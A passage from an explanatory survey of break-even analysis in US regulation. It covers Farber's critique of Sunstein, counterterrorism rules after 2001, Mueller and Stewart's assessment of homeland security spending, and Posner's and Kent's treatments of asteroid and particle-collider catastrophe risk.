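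The average depends heavily on the tail, the unlikely but extreme outcomes, which agencies are most likely to leave out. If the analyst ignores the chance of 20 million deaths, the policy appears to return only a fifth of its cost. One remedy is a second break-even calculation for the tail. With these two possible tolls, the average reaches one million when the larger one has a chance of about 4%. Officials may find it hard to say whether the true chance is above or below 4%, but they can no longer reject the policy without considering the extreme case. The calculation needs a figure for the worst loss, which is a problem if the loss has no clear upper limit.

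### Comparing unlike things

Farber's other main objection is to Sunstein's use of comparison cases. Sunstein thinks it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter, or a modest improvement in water quality, as highly as a human life. Farber replies that the $9 million figure for a human life comes from the extra pay that workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, while the value of an otter comes from tourism, its role in the ecosystem and people's wish to prevent suffering. He says that judging by intuition which is larger is like "comparing the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". He suspects that otters would be worth less than $9 million each but would not be surprised if blue whales were worth more.

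He also shows how easily the wording of a question can reverse the intuition. Many people might pay about 25 cents, the price of one cigarette, to keep a gallon of pollution out of a lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, paying that much per gallon would come to about $11 million a year, more than the value of a statistical life.

Sunstein recognises this problem too. The Justice Department defended part of a rule on accessible toilets by saying that it would break even if users valued the improvement at about $2.20 per visit. He points out that $2 per visit comes to $1,200 a year for someone who makes 600 visits, which sounds much less trivial.

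The objection to comparison cases is weaker for probabilities, because the annual chances of two disasters are at least in the same units. The comparison can still be poor if the disasters have different causes.

In a footnote, Farber adds that break-even analysis encourages agencies to compare a proposed rule only with having no rule. The prison rape rule passed its break-even test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter standards. The Justice Department declined, for reasons Farber considers dubious. Under the applicable executive order, agencies were to choose the version of a rule with the greatest net benefits, and a rule that passes by a wide margin may well be too weak.

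### Farber's alternatives

Farber thinks other methods, some of them more formal, may handle uncertainty better than break-even analysis. One of the formal methods is expert elicitation, a careful survey of specialists about how likely the harm is. It brings in people from outside the agency, which reduces the danger of groupthink. Similar surveys can ask the public what an unpriced benefit is worth to them. Farber sees no reason why an official's intuition about the value of sea otters should count for more than a bus driver's. Both kinds of survey can replace break-even analysis or supplement it by providing the benchmark it needs.

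Another formal method is the α-maxmin rule. For each option, the decision-maker calculates the expected result under the most pessimistic and most optimistic plausible probabilities, then takes a weighted average, with weight α on the pessimistic result. Suppose the annual probability of the catastrophe in the standard example is between 0.05% and 1%. Without the policy, the expected loss is $100 billion a year at the high end and $5 billion at the low end. With the policy, the figures are $92 billion and $6.5 billion, including the policy's cost. The policy has the lower weighted loss if α is more than about 16%.

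This rule gives an answer when the range includes values on both sides of p*, where break-even analysis leaves the choice open. Farber also likes that it makes officials write down a worst case. But the evidence does not determine α, which represents a mixture of pessimism and hunch. Officials who could not agree whether the probability was above 0.2% may not agree whether α should be above 16% either. The rule also depends on the ends of the range. If the pessimistic probability were 2% instead of 1%, the policy would need an α of only about 8%. An agency that tends to overlook extreme outcomes would get this calculation wrong too.

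Farber's less formal alternative is to describe the uncertainty in words and leave readers to weigh it. US securities regulators ask companies to do this for many of the risks in their annual reports. When Farber wrote, the rules on environmental impact statements required agencies to discuss catastrophic effects, even improbable ones, if credible scientific evidence supported them. He also recommends scenario analysis, in which officials work through several possible futures, because it may push them to question their assumptions.

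Farber points out that Sunstein cites no experiments or follow-up studies showing that officials decide better with break-even analysis than with a qualitative discussion. That is a serious gap in Sunstein's case, though Farber has no such studies for his alternatives and calls his own conclusions tentative. An agency can add a break-even figure to a qualitative discussion as easily as to a set of scenarios, so it doesn't have to choose between break-even analysis and qualitative discussion.

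Finally, Farber suggests that agencies could resolve doubtful cases by following the priorities Congress has written into law. The Clean Air Act calls for a margin of safety in air quality standards, and the Prison Rape Elimination Act aims at "zero tolerance". Where a statute sets no priority, he would give weight to the regulatory philosophy of the elected administration. An advantage of this approach is that voters can hold someone responsible. But a presumption in favour of protection does not determine how much to spend on it, since it would favour a $2 billion policy and a $200 billion one equally. The approach also offers little help with a danger that Congress has never considered.

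### Deciding or informing

Farber accepts that his formal methods lead to the same choice as break-even analysis when every plausible outcome lies on one side of the break-even point. He and Sunstein disagree about the remaining cases. Officials can use Sunstein's conditional justification to see what they would have to believe to adopt the rule, but, as Sunstein admits, they may not be able to tell from it whether to believe it. Farber's doubts about letting the method decide are therefore most persuasive in these cases, but Sunstein still has a good argument for publishing the break-even figure.

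Even a break-even figure meant only to inform can mislead. Farber worries that it may make a choice officials made on political grounds look objective. If an agency follows a low break-even point with several pages on how terrible the disaster would be, many readers will conclude that the policy passes, although the agency has shown only that it might. To guard against this, the agency can state its evidence about the real probability next to the break-even figure, or say that it has none.

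In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, another reply to Sunstein, Revesz (2014) considers break-even analysis useful but second-best to measuring the benefit. He argues that "unquantifiable" benefits are ones that nobody has quantified yet. Economists once considered the value of a statistical life and the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide unquantifiable, but agencies now use figures for both. Sunstein's camera survey fits this pattern, since it put a rough price on a benefit that NHTSA had said it could not yet quantify. Revesz welcomes the push for break-even analysis as long as it does not divert money and attention from research to quantify benefits.

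## Counterterrorism rules and spending after September 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government wrote many new security rules and greatly increased its spending on counterterrorism. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) came to rely on break-even analysis to assess its rules, because it could estimate what they cost but not how many attacks they would prevent. Critics later used the same method to argue against the spending.

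### Why the department could not estimate benefits

The cost of a security rule is mostly fees, equipment, staff and travellers' time, all of which analysts can estimate. The benefit is the damage that the prevented attacks would have caused. In 2011 Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS that controls the borders, sponsored a workshop on how to measure that benefit. The research organisation RAND ran it with a consulting firm, Industrial Economics.

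RAND's 2012 report on the workshop explains why the historical record is of little help. The United States has had few attacks or attempted attacks, and they differ too much for analysts to extrapolate from them. Even a careful estimate of past risk would not show whether a new security measure caused a later change in risk. Terrorists also adapt, so a measure that would have stopped the last plot may not stop the next one. Agencies sometimes cannot publish their models or let outsiders check them, because the details might help an attacker.

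CBP hoped to find a better method than break-even analysis, but the participants did not offer one. They thought a full cost-benefit analysis was probably neither attainable nor desirable with so much uncertainty, and they advised CBP to make its break-even analyses more descriptive. One suggestion was a "logic model", which sets out each step by which a rule is supposed to reduce attacks. For a passport rule, the steps might be that officers check identities more reliably, a known suspect therefore cannot enter under a false name, and the plot fails without him. A sceptic can then question a particular step instead of a single number for the whole rule.

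### The border document rule

The best-documented example is the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative. US citizens and many visitors could once enter the United States from Canada, Mexico and some other nearby countries without a passport. A 2004 law required the government to identify these travellers more reliably. In response, DHS and the State Department proposed that US citizens arriving by land show a passport, a new, simpler passport card, or a card from one of CBP's trusted-traveller programmes.

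Industrial Economics estimated that CBP's preferred version of the rule would cost $360 million a year over ten years. That includes the price of the documents, the value to travellers of the trips they would give up, and the government's cost of reading the cards and doing extra inspections. Other versions of the rule, and other assumptions about future traffic and the discount rate, gave costs of $260 million to $520 million.

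LaTourrette and Willis estimated the loss that the rule might reduce using a model from Risk Management Solutions, a company that estimates catastrophe risks for insurers. The model covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. For each combination of attack and target, a panel of experts on terrorists' intentions and capabilities estimates the probability, and physical modelling of the attack provides the damage. Multiplying each probability by the damage and adding up the results gives the country's expected annual loss. The standard estimate was 450 deaths, about 8,350 injuries (most of them minor) and $1.3 billion in property damage and interrupted business.

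LaTourrette and Willis then valued the deaths and injuries in three ways. The "cost of injury" method counts only medical bills and lost work, which comes to about $1.1 million per death. The "willingness to pay" method uses a VSL of $3 million or $6 million and adds $79,000 for each injury that is more than minor. The "quality of life" method values an injury as a fraction of a death, depending on how much it impairs the victim's life. They also repeated the calculation with half and twice the standard level of risk.

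They solved for the critical risk reduction, r*, and took the rule's cost and the expected annual loss as given:

| Valuation of deaths and injuries | Annual loss at standard risk | r* at half the standard risk | r* at standard risk | r* at twice the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of injury | $2.1 billion | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| Willingness to pay, $3 million VSL | $2.7 billion | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
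| Quality of life, $3 million VSL | $3.2 billion | 22% | 11% | 5.6% |
| Willingness to pay, $6 million VSL | $4.1 billion | 18% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Quality of life, $6 million VSL | $5.2 billion | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest. LaTourrette and Willis give less weight to the top row because medical bills and lost wages leave out most of what people would pay to avoid being killed or hurt. Without that row, r* at the standard risk is between 7% and 13%. But they halved and doubled the risk for illustration, since they found the real uncertainty hard to characterise, and it could easily be greater than this range.

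These percentages are harder to achieve than they look, because they are shares of all expected terrorism losses in the United States. The document rule can do little to stop plotters who are already in the country, who arrive by air, or who have valid papers in their own names. If a quarter of the expected loss came from plots that depend on someone crossing a land border with weak or false documents, the rule would have to prevent about half of that loss to reduce the total by 13%.

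The model covers only losses that commercial insurers would normally pay for, so it leaves out government buildings and employees, victims who were not at work, and the wider economic damage after an attack. Including these would raise the expected loss and lower r*. The cost estimate leaves out any trade with Canada and Mexico that the rule might discourage, and including that loss would raise r*.

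The biggest omission may be shorter waits at the border, a benefit unrelated to terrorism. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security and Department of State* (2008), a review of the final rule by Congress's audit office, reports that the two departments also calculated the critical risk reduction. They estimated that the shorter waits could be worth between $2.4 billion and $3.3 billion, and put the rule's total cost from 2005 to 2018 at $3.3 billion with a 3% discount rate.

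If those totals are comparable, the rule might pay for itself even if it prevented no terrorism. At the low end of the range, security benefits would need to cover only the remaining $0.9 billion, or about $80 million a year. With an expected annual loss of $2.7 billion, r* would then be about 3% instead of 13%. The case for the rule may therefore depend more on drivers' waiting times at the border than on any estimate from the terrorism model.

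### How the choice of scenario changes the answer

In many security analyses, the analyst chooses one kind of attack, estimates its damage, and divides the annual cost of the rule by that figure, rather than starting from an expected loss for the whole country. The result is the number of such attacks the rule must prevent each year to break even, which is the break-even risk reduction, Δp*, expressed as a rate. The calculation requires no estimate of how likely the attack is, but the result depends heavily on which attack the analyst chooses.

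LaTourrette and Willis demonstrate this with a nuclear explosion in an American city. The insurance model includes 740 versions of this attack, which vary in location and bomb size and cause an average loss of $42 billion. LaTourrette and Willis calculate that the border rule, at an assumed cost of $425 million a year, breaks even if it prevents one explosion every 100 years. For the worst version, which causes $625 billion of damage, it needs to prevent only one every 1,400 years or so. The mildest version causes $2 billion of damage, and dividing that by the rule's annual cost gives one every five years. The required rate therefore varies by a factor of about 300 within this one type of attack.

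The break-even threshold is lowest for the most severe attacks, which are also the least likely. The threshold of one attack every 1,400 years should be compared with the chance of a nuclear attack of that size, which is much smaller than the chance of any terrorist attack. A reader who uses the larger chance will judge the rule too favourably.

An agency can therefore make a rule look better by describing a worse attack. OIRA found a troubling example in two DHS rules, both meant to keep suspected terrorists off aircraft. The first, for the Advance Passenger Information System (APIS), required airlines on international routes to send passenger lists to the government before departure. The second, for the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) proposed Secure Flight programme, would also require passenger lists, starting with domestic flights. DHS planned for Secure Flight to take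 over the international screening later.

In a letter to the department's general counsel, OIRA (2007) pointed out that the least costly attack in the Secure Flight analysis caused more damage than the most costly attack in the APIS analysis, although the two rules were meant to stop very similar and perhaps identical attacks. OIRA asked TSA to add at least one less costly scenario so that readers could compare the rules.

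Overlapping scenarios would make the two analyses comparable, but they would not show which scenario is realistic. If both agencies chose an extreme attack, both rules would look more worthwhile than they are. The insurance model avoids this problem by including both mild and severe attacks, each weighted by its probability. LaTourrette and Willis prefer that approach for a broad measure such as the border rule, and they think single scenarios suit measures that protect one type of target or guard against one weapon. But with the insurance model, the analyst needs the attack probabilities that break-even analysis was supposed to make unnecessary.

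Secure Flight would have required passenger information 72 hours before departure, while the APIS rule accepted it up to 30 minutes before. In its letter, OIRA also asked the department to analyse a version of Secure Flight closer to the APIS requirement. Any costly addition to a rule needs its own break-even calculation, so the longer notice needed one regardless of the choice of scenario.

TSA was more open about scenarios in a 2008 proposal to extend security requirements to private jets and other aircraft weighing more than 12,500 pounds. It estimated the cost at $1.4 billion over ten years, discounted at 7%, which is equivalent to about $200 million a year. TSA analysed four attack scenarios and drew break-even curves for three of them, showing how likely each attack had to be for the rule's benefits to equal its cost. *Large Aircraft Security Program, Other Aircraft Operator Security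 Program*, a review by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, calls the curves a potential best practice, although TSA had not labelled the axes.

For a rule at that price, Δp* is 20 percentage points a year if an attack costs $1 billion and 0.4 points if it costs $50 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on how much damage a private jet could do. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center complained that TSA's figure for an attack like that of September 2001 came from an apparently unpublished report. They also gave the analysis zero out of five for evidence that the rule would produce the promised results, because TSA had not shown that earlier aviation rules had worked.

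### Assumptions about effectiveness

Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, observe that security rules had mostly not undergone the cost-benefit analysis that is routine for transport, environmental and safety rules. They identify key assumptions implicit in the department's break-even analyses and suggest how it could gradually move to explicit cost-benefit analysis.

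When an agency divides a rule's cost by the damage from one attack, it gets the number of attacks the rule must prevent to break even. Readers can easily overlook the rule's effectiveness and mistake this for the number of attacks that must be likely without the rule. For the average nuclear scenario, the border rule has to prevent one explosion every 100 years. If it would stop only one nuclear plot in ten, a plot that would otherwise succeed would have to occur every ten years.

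An analysis can also implicitly assume that terrorists who cannot carry out one attack give up. LaTourrette and Willis warn that they may choose a less protected target instead, in which case the measure has moved the risk without reducing it. Suppose a rule prevents ten attacks on aircraft, but the plotters carry out four equally damaging attacks on trains. The real benefit is six attacks prevented, so r is 40% lower and p* is two-thirds higher than an analysis of aircraft alone would show.

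Break-even analysis can also understate a rule's benefits. A rule may discourage plots that regulators never considered, or give the government information that is useful for other purposes. Participants in the RAND workshop thought agencies might be overlooking the second kind of benefit. They cited the "10+2" cargo rule, which requires importers to tell CBP more about shipments before they arrive by sea. The information could help other agencies, and perhaps shippers, but a break-even analysis based on one attack scenario would not count these benefits.

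### Why air marshals fail the test

The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller have used break-even analysis to criticise US counterterrorism spending. In a study of aviation security, they calculated that the benefits of armed air marshals would exceed their cost only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. For barriers in front of the cockpit, the threshold was one attack every 200 years. The difference is partly due to cost. The marshals' budget was about $950 million a year, and airlines lost roughly another $250 million by giving them free seats, usually in first class.

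The other reason is that marshals add little to existing security. Stewart and Mueller assume that each of eleven checks before boarding has a 10% chance of stopping a hijacker, which gives a combined chance of 69%. They then allow for passengers, crew, other law enforcement officers on board, and a hardened cockpit door that works 75% of the time. On these assumptions, all these measures together stop 93% of hijackings. Marshals would almost certainly stop a hijacking on their own flight, but press reports suggested that they were on fewer than 5% of flights. Stewart and Mueller double that to 10% because marshals may be sent to flights at higher risk. Marshals would therefore stop about a tenth of the remaining 7% of hijackings, which adds less than one percentage point to the 93%.

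The $50 billion loss estimate is based on the attacks of September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon cost about $10 billion, including its effects on business and tourism, and each of the two aircraft strikes on the World Trade Center cost up to $100 billion. The estimate is a judgment within that range rather than an average of many events, but even a loss of $200 billion would not justify the spending on air marshals.

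Armed pilots are much more cost-effective than air marshals. A programme that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns cost $22 million a year and, by Stewart and Mueller's estimate, reduced the risk by about 2%. The programme breaks even at an attack probability of roughly 2% a year. An armed pilot costs about $15 per flight, compared with $3,300 for a marshal, and armed pilots cover about five times as many flights.

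Stewart and Mueller compare these thresholds with experience and conclude that attacks frequent enough to justify the marshals are "scarcely being observed". The strength of that evidence depends on the baseline. If we count only hijackings that would get past every other layer of security, marshals would stop a tenth of them, and p* would be $1.2 billion divided by a tenth of $50 billion, or 24% a year.

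If such hijackings occurred at exactly that rate, and marshals stopped one in ten, there would be about an 11% chance of a decade with no successful attack. The lack of a successful attack in the ten years after September 2001 is therefore only moderate evidence that the marshals fail to break even. The shortage of attempts is stronger evidence, because at the break-even rate the other layers would have to be stopping more than three serious hijacking plots a year, and it is hard to believe that so many went unnoticed. But Stewart and Mueller's layers include deterrence as well as arrests and locked doors, so some of those plots might have ended before anyone could detect them.

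Analysts can also set a stricter standard than breaking even on average. In an earlier study of full-body scanners at airports, Stewart and Mueller treated losses and effectiveness as uncertain and calculated the attack rate at which they could be 90% sure that the scanners were worth their cost. They found a rate of between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year. Agencies should not compare such a figure with an ordinary break-even rate for another measure, because the two use different standards.

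### The increase in homeland security spending

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, apply the method to the entire increase in domestic spending after September 2001. They were responding to the Department of Homeland Security, which rarely quantified the danger. They found that its reports described the likelihood of an attack only in words such as "high" and "imminent". The department had also often ranked targets by adding a score for likelihood to a score for vulnerability and consequences, so a valuable target could receive protection even if nobody would ever attack it.

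By 2009 annual counterterrorism spending was about $75 billion higher than in 2001. Federal homeland security accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local government for $10 billion. Mueller and Stewart's total leaves out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, company spending, and losses such as airport delays. It also leaves out an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year among people who drove to avoid those delays.

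They assume that the security measures from before the attacks, together with a more alert public, remove 50% of the risk. The new spending removes a further 45 percentage points, which leaves 5%. They consider this generous to the government, because the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first. With C at $75 billion and r at 45%, they solve for the number of attacks per year:

| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed to break even |
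|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $100 billion | About 2 a year |
| $200 billion (September 2001) | About 1 a year |
| $1 trillion (nuclear attack on a port) | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion (nuclear attack on central New York) | 1 every 30 years |

The figure that attracted most attention is 1,667, the number of attacks the new spending would have to prevent each year to break even if each attack caused a loss of $100 million. Mueller and Stewart think the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010 might have caused roughly that much loss if it had worked. In an article for Slate, they write that the spending would have to prevent more than four such attacks every day.

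That description is slightly wrong. The new spending has to prevent 750 attacks a year to save $75 billion at $100 million per attack. The figure of 1,667 is how many attacks there would be with no protection. Of these, the older measures and the alert public would stop about 833, the new spending would stop 750, and 83 would succeed. That is still about two attacks a day for the new spending to prevent, so the correction does little to help the government's case.

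Each row of the table is also calculated as if only one size of attack could occur. Security spending guards against all sizes at once, so their expected losses should be added together. On Mueller and Stewart's assumptions, the spending pays for itself if the total expected loss without any protection is at least $167 billion a year. Suppose that, without protection, there would be ten $100 million attacks a year, a repeat of September 2001 every 20 years and a $5 trillion nuclear attack every 200 years. The expected loss would be $36 billion a year, including $25 billion from the nuclear attack. That total is far below $167 billion, so the spending would not pay for itself.

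A result for total spending does not apply to every individual measure. Mueller and Stewart say that some measures, such as hardened cockpit doors, may be worth their cost. They estimate that protecting an ordinary office building would be worthwhile only if a sizeable attack on it were 1,000 times more likely than it is.

### What the historical record can show

Mueller and Stewart base their benchmark mainly on history. They calculate that an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack has been about 1 in 3.5 million a year. In the years after 2001, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. Most of their attacks caused less than $1 million of property damage and killed few people, so even $100 million is a high estimate of the losses from a typical successful attack.

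They also infer the probability of an attack from insurance prices. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a property worth $303 million was $9,541 a year. Dividing the premium by the value gives an annual probability of less than 1 in 30,000 that an attack would destroy the property. But if a typical attack would destroy only a tenth of the value, the same premium implies that an attack is ten times as likely. The federal government also shared insurers' losses, which probably made the premiums lower than the risk alone would justify.

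The low rate of attacks after 2001 could mean that there was little danger or that the government's security measures prevented many attacks. The record shows what happened with the policy in place, whereas p is the probability of an attack without it.

Mueller and Stewart accept that relaxing security might increase the danger, but they argue that American deaths from terrorism would have to rise 35-fold before the risk became unacceptable by the standards regulators use elsewhere. That would require an attack like September 2001 at least once a year. They add that even if every plot exposed in the United States since 2001 had succeeded, the likely toll would have been much lower than that.

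Exposed plots are better evidence than successful attacks because they include many that the police stopped. But they still leave out people who never began a plot because they expected to fail. A risk below the level that regulators consider unacceptable can also be worth reducing if the reduction is cheap enough.

Mueller and Stewart's own assumptions allow a more direct test. If all protection together removes 95% of the risk, the losses that still occur are 5% of what they would otherwise have been. The new spending removes 45%, so it saves nine times the loss that remains. It therefore breaks even if the remaining loss is about $8.3 billion a year. The table below combines this ratio with the insurance model's estimates for 2006, which already reflect the security in place at the time:

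| Evidence about the remaining loss | Remaining loss per year | Loss prevented by the new spending |
|---|---|---|
| One successful $100 million attack a year | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Insurance model, standard risk, $3 million VSL (willingness to pay) | $2.7 billion | $24 billion |
| Insurance model, standard risk, $6 million VSL (quality of life) | $5.2 billion | $47 billion |
| Insurance model, twice the standard risk, $6 million VSL (quality of life) | $10 billion | $90 billion |

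The damage in the first row is more than the United States usually suffered in the years after 2001, yet even at that level the benefits of the spending fall far short of its $75 billion cost. With the insurance model's standard estimates, the spending recovers between a third and two-thirds of its cost. If the risk is twice as high, the spending pays for itself. Someone who trusts the experts behind the model could reasonably think the spending somewhat excessive, while someone who trusts the record of actual damage would think almost all of it wasted.

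The experts' estimate looks high. The model's 450 deaths a year include only people at work, yet they are about five times what a risk of 1 in 3.5 million implies for a population of 300 million. If the real expected loss were a fifth of the model's, the border document rule would have to remove about 65% of all terrorism losses instead of 13%. But the historical average may be too low, because much of the danger may come from attacks that would kill thousands but are too rare to appear in a few decades of records.

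The answer also depends heavily on how effective the new spending is assumed to be. If it removes 49 percentage points of the original risk instead of 45, only 1% remains, and the spending saves 49 times the remaining loss. Even the model's lowest figure in the table, $2.7 billion, would then imply savings of about $130 billion. If the spending removes only 10 points, 40% of the risk remains, and it saves a quarter of the remaining loss, or less than $1 billion using the same figure. No one has measured the spending's effectiveness well enough to choose between these cases.

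Better evidence about effectiveness would therefore help more than another estimate of the damage from an attack. The RAND workshop recommended that CBP introduce some rules through pilot programmes or in phases, so that analysts could compare places with and without them. CBP had already issued the 10+2 cargo rule in interim form so that it could learn about the effects and adjust the final version. Attacks are too rare for such a comparison to show how many a rule prevents, but it could show, for example, how often officers detect testers carrying false documents before and after a change. Those results would at least put an upper limit on how much the rule could achieve.

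## Posner on asteroids and particle colliders

Mueller and Stewart used break-even arithmetic to argue that the United States spent too much on counterterrorism. Seven years earlier, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and law professor, had used the same calculation to argue that the country spent too little on guarding against even larger disasters. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner tried to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to human extinction, although its probability is often unknown. His four main cases are asteroid impacts, an accident at a particle collider, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism.

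### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

When a disaster's frequency is roughly known, Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, compares the annual cost of protection with the average annual loss. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, for example, kills an average of 2,500 a year. For disasters of unknown probability, he proposes "inverse cost-benefit analysis", which he also explains in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). This method divides what the government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. Spending $1 billion to avert a $100 billion loss implies a probability of 1%. If independent estimates of the probability are much higher, the government may be spending too little.

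This division gives the break-even risk reduction, Δp* = C/L. Posner uses it to infer the probability implied by existing spending, whereas a break-even analyst uses it to find the probability that would justify a policy. He also assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If the $1 billion removed only a tenth of the risk, the implied probability would be 10%.

Posner calls the result "just a clue" because it compares total spending with the total expected loss. If the true probability is 10% and the expected loss is $10 billion, the first $1 billion of spending might cut the expected loss to $500 million. Another $1 billion could save at most $500 million, so the government should stop at $1 billion, even though that spending implies a probability of only 1%.

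### The asteroid figures

When Posner wrote, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on mapping large asteroids that come dangerously close to the Earth. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, sets out his calculations for two sizes of asteroid. One about two kilometres across would kill 1.5 billion people, which at $2 million per life is a loss of $3,000 trillion. One ten kilometres across would kill all six billion people. Posner doubles that number to allow for people who would never be born, but he values each life at only $50,000, which gives a loss of $600 trillion.

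| | Two-kilometre asteroid | Ten-kilometre asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (L) | $3 quadrillion | $600 trillion |
| Annual probability implied by $4 million of spending (C/L) | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 150 million |
| Estimated annual probability (p) | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 75 million |
| Expected annual loss (pL) | $12 billion | $8 million |
| Share of the risk the spending must remove (r*) | 0.03% | 50% |

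For the smaller asteroid, the estimated probability is 3,000 times the implied one. Posner concludes that the government should spend more, and Parson finds this persuasive. The last row shows why, since the mapping pays for itself if it removes just one part in 3,000 of the risk. A map cannot stop an asteroid, but it could give years of warning, and Posner thinks engineers could deflect an asteroid still millions of miles away. Parson points out that nobody was paying to develop that ability, and its cost would have to be added to C.

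Oddly, the death of everyone costs a fifth as much in the table as the death of a quarter of humanity, because Posner cuts the value of a life about a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million. Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, explains that the $50,000 figure assumes people will pay very little to avoid tiny risks, and that Posner considers it conservative. Parson rejects the reasons for the cut. The lack of studies on what people pay to avoid such small risks is not evidence that the value of a life falls. People do ignore many tiny risks, but they tend to overestimate the ones they dread. If lives are also valued at $2 million each for the larger asteroid, r* drops from 50% to about 1%.

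Posner's cut causes a further problem for break-even analysis because it makes the loss L depend on the unknown probability p. If a policy would eliminate an extinction risk, the expected loss it prevents is $600 million when the annual risk is just under one in a million and $24 billion when it is just over. A policy costing $1 billion and one costing $20 billion would therefore have the same break-even probability of one in a million.

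It can also be unclear what to count as C. Posner divides $2 billion of annual biodefence spending by a $1 quadrillion loss from an attack that kills 100 million Americans, to get an implied probability of 1 in 500,000. In Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, the journalist Ronald Bailey objects that intelligence work, military operations and medical research also protect against such an attack. Counting them, he guesses an implied probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That would require annual spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion, most of which serves other purposes too, so his figure is probably too high. But his objection is a serious one for inferring a probability from existing spending, though it matters less in a break-even analysis of a new policy, which has its own budget.

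### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Physicists built it to study the earliest history of the universe by smashing gold nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision might create a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks, and that the strangelet would convert the planet into a dense sphere about 100 metres across.

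*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists the conditions for a collider to cause a strange matter disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, it would have to form negatively charged clumps that lasted long enough, and the collider would have to be able to make one. The clump would then have to survive as it slowed down in ordinary matter, and absorb nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

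Here the government is considering an activity that might cause a catastrophe, so the calculation is reversed. The collider breaks even when the expected loss from an accident equals the collider's net benefit, so the break-even accident probability is that net benefit divided by L.

Posner reports that RHIC cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run. He makes a "wild guess" that its research is worth $250 million a year, values extinction at $600 trillion as before, and puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year. Parson totals these figures over ten years at a 3% discount rate. Without the accident risk, the collider's benefits exceed its costs by about $400 million, but the expected loss from an accident is about $500 million, so the project fails the cost-benefit test.

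The collider fails Posner's cost-benefit test only narrowly. With his other inputs fixed, the break-even accident probability is about 1 in 12 million a year, close to his guess. By 2004 the $600 million construction cost was already spent. Running the finished collider brought a net benefit of $120 million a year, so it was worth running unless the annual accident probability exceeded 1 in 5 million. Posner's figures imply that the government should not have built the collider but should have kept it running once it was built.

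The threshold depends heavily on the value of the research and the value of a life:

| Annual value of the research | Build and run (L = $600 trillion) | Run once built (L = $600 trillion) | Run once built ($10 million per living person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Not worth building at any risk | 1 in 8.6 million | 1 in 860 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500 million |
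| $1 billion | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 690,000 | 1 in 69 million |

Posner suspects that the collider's research is worth much less than $250 million to anyone but physicists. Even a perfectly safe collider should close if its research is worth less than $130 million a year. Parson thinks some people would argue that the research is worth $1 billion.

### Kent's critique of the risk assessments

Two groups of physicists had calculated upper limits on the probability of a strangelet accident. Both relied on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that cause similar collisions in nature. The Moon has survived these collisions for 4.5 billion years, and stars do not explode as often as they would if natural strangelets were destroying them. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the risk below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Brookhaven's own group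 calculated limits from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist who first circulated his critique in 2000, emphasises that these are limits, not estimates. The true risk may well be zero. Posner's guess of 1 in 10 million a year falls between two such limits, so it could be far too high.

Kent argues that an upper limit on the risk is reassuring on its own only if we would still go ahead knowing that the risk equaled that limit. With six billion people alive, the CERN group's limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest Brookhaven limit allows 60,000. He doubts that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If society is risk-averse, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the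 CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent derives an acceptable limit from British policy on nuclear waste. Regulators required the risk of some rare natural events at a disposal site, which might kill about five people, to stay below one in a million a year. That allows five expected deaths per million years. Dividing that rate by the world's six billion people gives a limit on extinction risk of about 1 in 10^15 (a million billion) a year. The CERN group's limit is two million times higher.

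Counting future lives tightens the limit to 1 in 10^22 a year. Kent supposes that ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^17 lives, roughly ten million times the number alive today.

Kent's limit leaves out the benefits of the research, so it is not a break-even probability. The finished collider would break even at 1 in 10^15 a year only if each living person's death counted as a loss of $20 trillion. Kent accepts this criticism in part, but replies that it does not affect his argument about the 120 deaths, because people would reject those deaths even after considering the benefits. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not clearly support rejecting them. At $10 million each, 120 deaths cost $1.2 billion, exactly Posner's guess at the net benefit of running the collider for ten years. If people would still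 refuse, they must object to something besides the total cost, such as imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

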